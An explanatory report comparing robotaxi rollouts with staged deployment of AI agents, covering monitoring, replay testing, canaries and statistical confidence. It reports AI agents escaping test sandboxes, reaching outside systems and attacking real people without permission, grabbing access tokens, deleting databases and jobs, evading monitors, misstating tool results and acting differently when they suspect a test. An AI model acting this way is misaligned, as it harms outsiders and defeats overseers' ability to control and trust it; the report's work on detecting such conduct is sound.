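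### What reached the regulators

The road phases established that driverless cars could handle ordinary trips in large numbers. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California. From the start of 2023 to that point, its cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state, but only 32.3 million of those were with a passenger on board, so there was nobody in the car to complain about the driving during the other 29.2 million.

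The San Francisco transportation authority thought the public reported only a fraction of unplanned stops, because most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are around to notice. The DMV learned of stuck cars through social media and the news. The April 2026 rules now require companies to report stuck cars, with details such as how long each one blocked the road. But the definition covers only cars that someone must retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then continues by itself doesn't count, so many of the stops during the power cut might never have appeared in these reports.

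The new rules also let the DMV restrict a service without closing it. The DMV can require a company to run fewer cars, operate for fewer hours, use only certain roads, or keep a person on board. In November it used this power to bar Waymo's service from freeways while letting the company's city service continue. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to stop it from making payments while still letting it read invoices.

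Police officers can now record traffic violations by driverless cars in a notice to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may see only what the company hands over, as with Cruise's video.

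## Employee-only use of robotaxis and of AI agents

Robotaxi companies in California need a state permit before a driverless car can carry even their own employees. AI companies also tend to give new agents to their staff first, but they mostly decide for themselves when to start and what the agents may do. An employee-only phase protects people less when the system can also affect outsiders, and the company learns less from it when employees use the system differently from how customers will.

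### Who is protected

Limiting a robotaxi to employees keeps the public from riding in it, but pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to the car from its first trip. Suppose 50 cars each make ten employee trips a day and pass 200 people on each trip. The cars carry a few hundred willing passengers a day but pass people 100,000 times, and none of those people agreed to take part. If the company later opens the same 500 trips to the public, the risk to people on the street stays about the same.

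Restricting an agent to employees limits who can give it tasks, but those tasks can still affect outsiders. An employee might ask the agent to write to a supplier or change code that customers depend on. An AI company can protect outsiders better than a robotaxi company can if it runs the agent on a network that is actually closed, because robotaxis have to use public roads.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left their test environments or reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in evaluations that should have had no internet connection. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents taking over an old German-language wiki. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it was announced. Reuters, citing Bloomberg,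 reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when it deliberately allowed Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real organisations and people who, like pedestrians near a test car, had not volunteered.

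### Employees may give an agent its widest scope

Zoox's first employee riders rode a shuttle between the company's offices, whereas AI companies' staff give their agents much more varied work. In early 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as the model its staff used most, for coding, generating data and other agentic work. By July they were also heavily using Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model known only as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that this work included writing software and producing training data for other models. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so its employee-only use isn't a step towards a public launch and has no obvious end.

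Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the company's ordinary access controls and monitoring. From April, Anthropic cut how many human and automated accounts had standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Not every automated account belongs to an AI agent, but these changes suggest that access had been broader than necessary.

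Few customers could give an agent comparable access. A customer's coding agent can damage that customer's software, but an agent inside Anthropic might damage the data or code used to train the next model. That harm might not appear until the new model was in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Judged by the worst possible failures, the employee-only stage may therefore have the widest scope of any rollout stage.

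| | Employee-only robotaxi | New agent used by an AI company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders it can affect | Anyone near the road | Anyone its messages, code or network access can reach |
| Scope compared with the later public service | Usually the same or narrower | Often wider, including internal code and computing clusters |
| Approval before employees start | A state permit in California | Mainly the company's own review |
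| Outsiders likely to notice a failure | Pedestrians, drivers and police | Few, unless the agent reaches an outside system |

The contrast has exceptions, since Waymo's employees also had a wider service than the public for the nearly two years when they could ride on freeways and the public could not. But Waymo was preparing to offer freeway rides to everyone, whereas Anthropic is not preparing to give its customers' agents access to its training systems.

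If employees give an agent its widest access at the start, the usual order of a staged rollout changes, because no earlier stage of real use can justify that access. The company has to rely on laboratory tests, experience with older models and whatever review it carries out first. Anthropic has a review process for new models before internal deployment. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that a separate compliance framework puts no binding conditions on internal use (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

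### What internal use revealed and what it missed

Internal use can expose dangerous behavior before most customers encounter it. NDTV reports that during pilot use of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff saw the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens, which give software access to other systems. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April ran on the same model and also used a token it had found on its own. Anthropic had published the warning sign, while rating the overall risk as very low but not negligible. Finding a fault internally protects customers only if the company removes it or limits the access that makes it dangerous.

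Other failures went unnoticed at first. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes one from the August risk report, in which an Anthropic employee ran unmonitored agents on a sensitive computing cluster and the agents deleted many other jobs. People noticed only because of the damage. An agent that had copied or altered something without causing obvious damage might have gone undetected for much longer.

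The test-environment incidents also show how incomplete a company's knowledge of its own agents can be. Anthropic started looking for such incidents in July, only after OpenAI disclosed one. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI risks, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January.

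Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, but finding four known incidents again is a fairly easy test. It doesn't measure how often the search would miss a kind of incident nobody had recognised before.

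The first search found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, while the UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The institute used one model and intentionally gave it internet access, so the conditions were very different and an average of the two rates would describe neither. Similarly, a company could lower its overall incident rate by running thousands of harmless internal tasks, without making the dangerous tasks any safer.

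Anthropic defends its internal monitoring by arguing that a model capable of causing serious, reversible harm would probably try more than once, that many attempts would happen where the company monitors, that monitoring would detect at least one, and that staff would then respond. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But that chance is zero if all ten happen where the company doesn't monitor, such as among the employee's agents on the cluster. And if the first attempt causes irreversible harm, detecting a later one is too late to prevent it.

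People working for the company can also lack safeguards that customers have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that affected about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. A missing filter doesn't make the product look broken, so contractors had no particular reason to complain.

### METR's review of the low-risk claim

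Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts on reasoning or aims that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

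Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

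The reason for a low risk estimate matters as much as the estimate. If Anthropic's monitoring had proved very reliable, some of the resulting confidence could carry over to the next model. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the argument for low risk weakens with each more capable successor, even if every internal phase reveals no problems.

A phase without warnings is also weaker evidence of safety if monitoring may miss problems. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is dangerously misaligned, and its monitoring would detect the problem 95% of the time. A phase without warnings would lower that estimate to about 0.6%. If monitoring would detect the problem only 30% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 7%.

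The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check for anything Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and they changed no conclusions during the process. They were in a weaker position than a regulator, and Cruise left even its regulators with an incomplete picture.

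METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It also judged catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had concluded in August that they hadn't. So two groups can look at much the same internal use and disagree about whether a condition for extra caution has been met. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

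METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents an external pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focuses on agents that might operate outside the developer's control.

### How staff differ from customers

A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination and has little other influence on the drive. Employees may travel at different times and to different places from the public, but on the same trip the car should drive much the same for both. An agent's user writes the instructions, grants the permissions and corrects mistakes as the agent works, so differences between staff and customers affect its results much more directly.

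Engineers at an AI company probably know which instructions their agents tend to misread, and many can spot a bad command before it runs. A customer running a small business may not know what an access token allows. The agent may therefore look safer when engineers use it than it will when customers do. But engineers may also give it more freedom and harder tasks, which would make it look less safe, so the company's internal failure rate could be higher or lower than the rate among customers.

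The work also differs. Anthropic's staff use agents heavily for software and research, and those sessions provide little evidence about how agents would negotiate with a supplier or handle a hotel's bookings. Suppose 3,000 employees each run 20 sessions a day for ten working days without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for such sessions is probably below one in 200,000. But all 600,000 sessions took place in one company, with its own mail system, security rules and ways of storing files, so they cover only one case of any failure that depends on how a business has set up its systems.

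Employees may tolerate faults that would make customers leave, because they expect early versions to break and often know a way around the problem. They can also get used to warnings. Anthropic found that some human reviewers had dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in place for longer. Those reviewers were judging training tasks, but a busy engineer could dismiss an agent's odd behavior just as easily.

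Staff are probably quicker to report an ordinary bug because they can send the whole record directly to the person who can fix it. They may be less willing to report a failure that exposes their own shortcut or would delay a launch their colleagues have worked on for months. A robotaxi company's employee may also hesitate, but a pedestrian or police officer can still report the car. When an AI agent fails inside the company, there may be no outsider to report it.

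### Why companies still start with staff

Companies still have good reasons to start with employees. Employees give feedback quickly, and engineers can ask them what they wanted, inspect the files and rerun the task. That is harder with customers' conversations, as Anthropic found in 2025. Employees can also run into failures that evaluations miss, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model.

Close observation is the strongest of these reasons if the company does observe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes ordinary use by staff as informal monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also sees value in properly monitored internal pilots, although he doubts that Anthropic would notice every serious failure. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees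 from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures would leave fewer sessions unchecked, which would make a clean internal record more informative.

A company can also withdraw an agent from its staff without interrupting a service that customers have paid for. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Telling thousands of businesses to stop using an agent for that long would have been much harder.

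This advantage shrinks as the company comes to depend on the agent. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If staff have rearranged their work around an agent, switching it off could delay research and even the repair of whatever went wrong. Engineers would then need a way to remove one permission, such as access to a training cluster, without stopping the agent's other work.

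## Ways to learn more before widening an agent's scope

When employees use an agent with real access, they already run the risk the company wants to measure. Before anyone has the new permission, the company can learn part of what it needs by recording what the agent would have done with it or by having the agent redo old work.

### A refund agent that pays nobody

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to decide refunds. In shadow mode, the agent reads all 20,000 requests in a month and proposes a payment for each. The software records the proposals but sends no money, and staff still decide the real refunds. The agent and the staff agree on 19,000 requests. Reviewers examine the other 1,000 and conclude that the agent was wrong on 400, which is 2% of all requests.

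The agent and the staff may also make the same mistake, such as missing a forged receipt, so the reviewers check 500 of the cases where the agent and staff agreed. If five of those decisions are wrong, there are probably about 190 shared errors in total, and the agent's error rate is closer to 3%.

This is a good estimate of how the agent judges requests while staff handle the consequences. It is a much weaker estimate of what would happen if the agent made the payments itself. If a customer asks for $80 and the agent proposes $40, staff may pay the $80 anyway, and the customer thanks them. Nobody learns whether the customer would have replied angrily to $40, or what the agent would have offered next.

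Customers also adapt to a live agent. If it pays small claims without asking for a photo, dishonest customers can discover this only once it starts paying. Some technical failures can't occur in shadow mode either, such as paying twice after a time-out, because the agent never contacts the payment service.

The problem grows with the length of the task. If the agent's proposal matches the staff's action 98% of the time at each step, it would match at all ten steps of a ten-step case about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, any proposals after the first mismatch respond to a situation that the agent's own actions would not have produced. The shop could get some of the missing evidence by letting the agent make real payments of up to $20 to a small random group of customers.

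### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI tests new models on past user conversations. It cuts a conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and two colleagues described an early version of this method in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, which used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases, with identifying details removed.

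An AI grader counted 20 kinds of bad behavior in the replayed answers and later in real use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They revised these after release because they had improved the method, but did so before looking at the real rates. Some forecasts were very close and others were poor:

| Behavior (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
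|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 did about as well overall, and replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviors.

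The forecast for the calculator trick was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live service, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A company can look for such differences before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the results with the real rates, which are already known. A written forecast also lets the company find out if it was wrong, as Waymo can by checking approvals against later driving.

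Replay is unlikely to find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they used have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool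 responses and read-only access to outside services. A real supplier might still have answered differently from the simulation.

Replay is least informative about a new permission. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. A company could replay old drafting requests with sending enabled and count how often the agent sends the message. But people who know that an agent can send messages will ask it for different things, and the old conversations don't include those requests.

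### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Even a test with no failures can show that some requests came closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use these near misses to predict failures in a much larger group of requests. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a particular kind of bad output, either by sampling many answers or, with less compute, by calculating how likely the model is to write one specific bad answer.

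They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern among the riskiest queries. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line, aψ + b. The riskiest of n queries is roughly at the top 1/n of the distribution, so its score Q satisfies:

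ln(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(ln n + b)/a and p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. By the formula, each tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln p by a third. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would have about a 1.7% chance, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no bad output.

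To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from small samples of them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Some forecasts missed by much more, mostly at probabilities close to zero, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and the forecasts of the highest risk were off by five percentage points on average.

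The method assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries and that the test is large enough to reveal the pattern among the riskiest queries. The first assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or a new permission attracts new kinds of task. The second fails if the danger is confined to a few unusual customers, such as the ten with a shared mailbox in the earlier example. If the test includes none of them, the scores of ordinary customers won't show the problem.

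### Planting faults to test the monitoring

A company can measure what share of an agent's failures its monitoring detects by planting known faults, such as simulated emails to the wrong person, without telling the reviewers. A forecast of how often the agent fails doesn't show this, and the seven-day canary example only assumed that monitoring detects one visible failure in five. If the company plants 60 faults and the monitoring finds 12, the estimated detection rate is 20%. With only 60 faults, the true rate for faults of this kind could be between about 11% and 32%.

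If the monitoring also found four real failures in the same period, the company would estimate that there were about 20 in total. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine, and they have probably built the monitoring to find the same faults. If it finds only 5% of real failures, those four suggest a total of about 80.

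Planted faults are better modeled on past failures than on invented ones. After incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use and built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behavior in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked a cheating-detection monitor against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

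Finding a few known incidents again is weak evidence that a search detects most incidents. Anthropic's wider transcript search found all four of its known incidents again, but even if the four were independent, that result would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. The four were also similar, as they all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of accidental internet connection.

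Detection rates can also change with the model. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards. Even so, a company that tested its monitoring on last year's model should test it again before giving a new model more access.

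### Keeping a long-term baseline group

Some harm never produces an incident that monitoring could find. If an agent accepts slightly worse terms from suppliers, each contract looks normal and the cost appears only in later bills. A company can look for this by randomly assigning some customers to keep approving each contract for a year while the agent accepts contracts on its own for the rest.

Suppose monthly supplier bills average $10,000, with a standard deviation of $4,000 between customers. Under a rule of thumb from Microsoft's engineers, the company needs about 1,000 customers in each group to detect a 5% rise, and it can do so without working out which contract caused the rise.

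A before-and-after comparison would be less reliable, as it is with ordinary software, partly because the behavior of AI models varies while they are in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of bad behavior, rates varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during that time, which may explain some of the variation.

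The baseline customers should get the same model updates and security fixes as everyone else, so that the groups differ only in the new permission. The company also has to keep customers who leave in the results, since those with the worst bills may leave first. A baseline group of this size is good for detecting a small loss spread over many customers, but it would probably miss a disaster that affects one customer in 100,000. The baseline customers also miss out on the permission's benefits. If it saves each business two hours a week, 1,000 customers would lose about 100,000 hours over a year without it.

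### How fast a clean record justifies expansion

A company with a clean record still has to decide how much larger the next stage should be. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses this problem for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new type will be safe over a lifetime of perhaps 100 million flights or more. They may justify flying a few aircraft for six months, and the record from those months then helps justify flying a larger fleet for the next six.

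Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a calculation, using driverless vehicles as their example. Engineers begin with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident. If it does have a fault, each task causes an accident with an unknown probability q. After T tasks without an accident, the chance that the next kT tasks will also be free of accidents is:

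(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T)

The engineers don't know q, so they use whichever value makes this chance lowest. The answer then depends only on P and k. If P is 92%, a clean record justifies 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be clean. A growing fleet completes that operation in less calendar time because more vehicles are on the road. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, one clean year supports about 17 more months.

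The hypothetical email agent would need a much larger multiple, because full service handles 100 times as many tasks in a week as the 1% canary. To be 95% confident after the canary that the first week at full service would pass without a serious failure, the company would have had to be almost 95% confident before the canary began, so the canary would add very little to its confidence.

Doubling the record at each step requires a prior confidence of only 82%. The company could give the agent to 1% of customers for two weeks, then expand each week to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on, reaching full service in the ninth week. Each time the company decides to expand, the chance of a serious failure during the next step would be at most 5%.

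But few engineers could be 82% sure that an agent built on a language model will never make a serious mistake. Bishop and colleagues think a zero failure rate is plausible mainly for very simple systems, such as a separate safety monitor in a controlled environment. In the refund example, that could be a small program that blocks any payment larger than the original purchase. For complex systems, they suggest using the probability that the failure rate is below a very small limit. This works for short periods, but over longer ones even a small failure rate adds up. In the basic model, a single accident also removes all confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault.

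The calculation assumes that q stays the same. A new model, permission or environment can change it, just as a car's summer record is weak evidence of how it will drive in winter. Bishop and colleagues would still count an old record under the "no worse" condition described earlier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a driverless car that has completed 200 scenarios in new conditions without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further old scenarios add little, because the engineers can't be certain that the new conditions are no worse.

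### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it changed its behavior.

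If suspicion does change behavior, though, it can greatly distort a safety estimate. Suppose a model does something harmful in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test tasks, it will do harm in about 0.18% of them. If it is suspicious in only 5% of ordinary tasks, it will do harm in about 1.9% of those, nearly 11 times the test rate. Of a thousand clean test runs, only about 40 would be ones where the model didn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, 40 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.5% when the model isn't suspicious.

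There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity, which linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

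In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the exercise. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

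Replay reduces this problem because the requests come from real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For each group of traditional evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests. Shadow mode also uses real requests, but an agent that never receives a payment confirmation might work out that its refunds aren't real. To make this less likely, engineers can have the software return a realistic confirmation.

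A canary is useful because its tasks and their consequences are real. But the agent may still notice how closely the company is watching, and 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. If the company reviews every action during the canary but only a small sample at full service, it should hide that difference from the agent. Otherwise, a clean record may apply only to an agent under close supervision.
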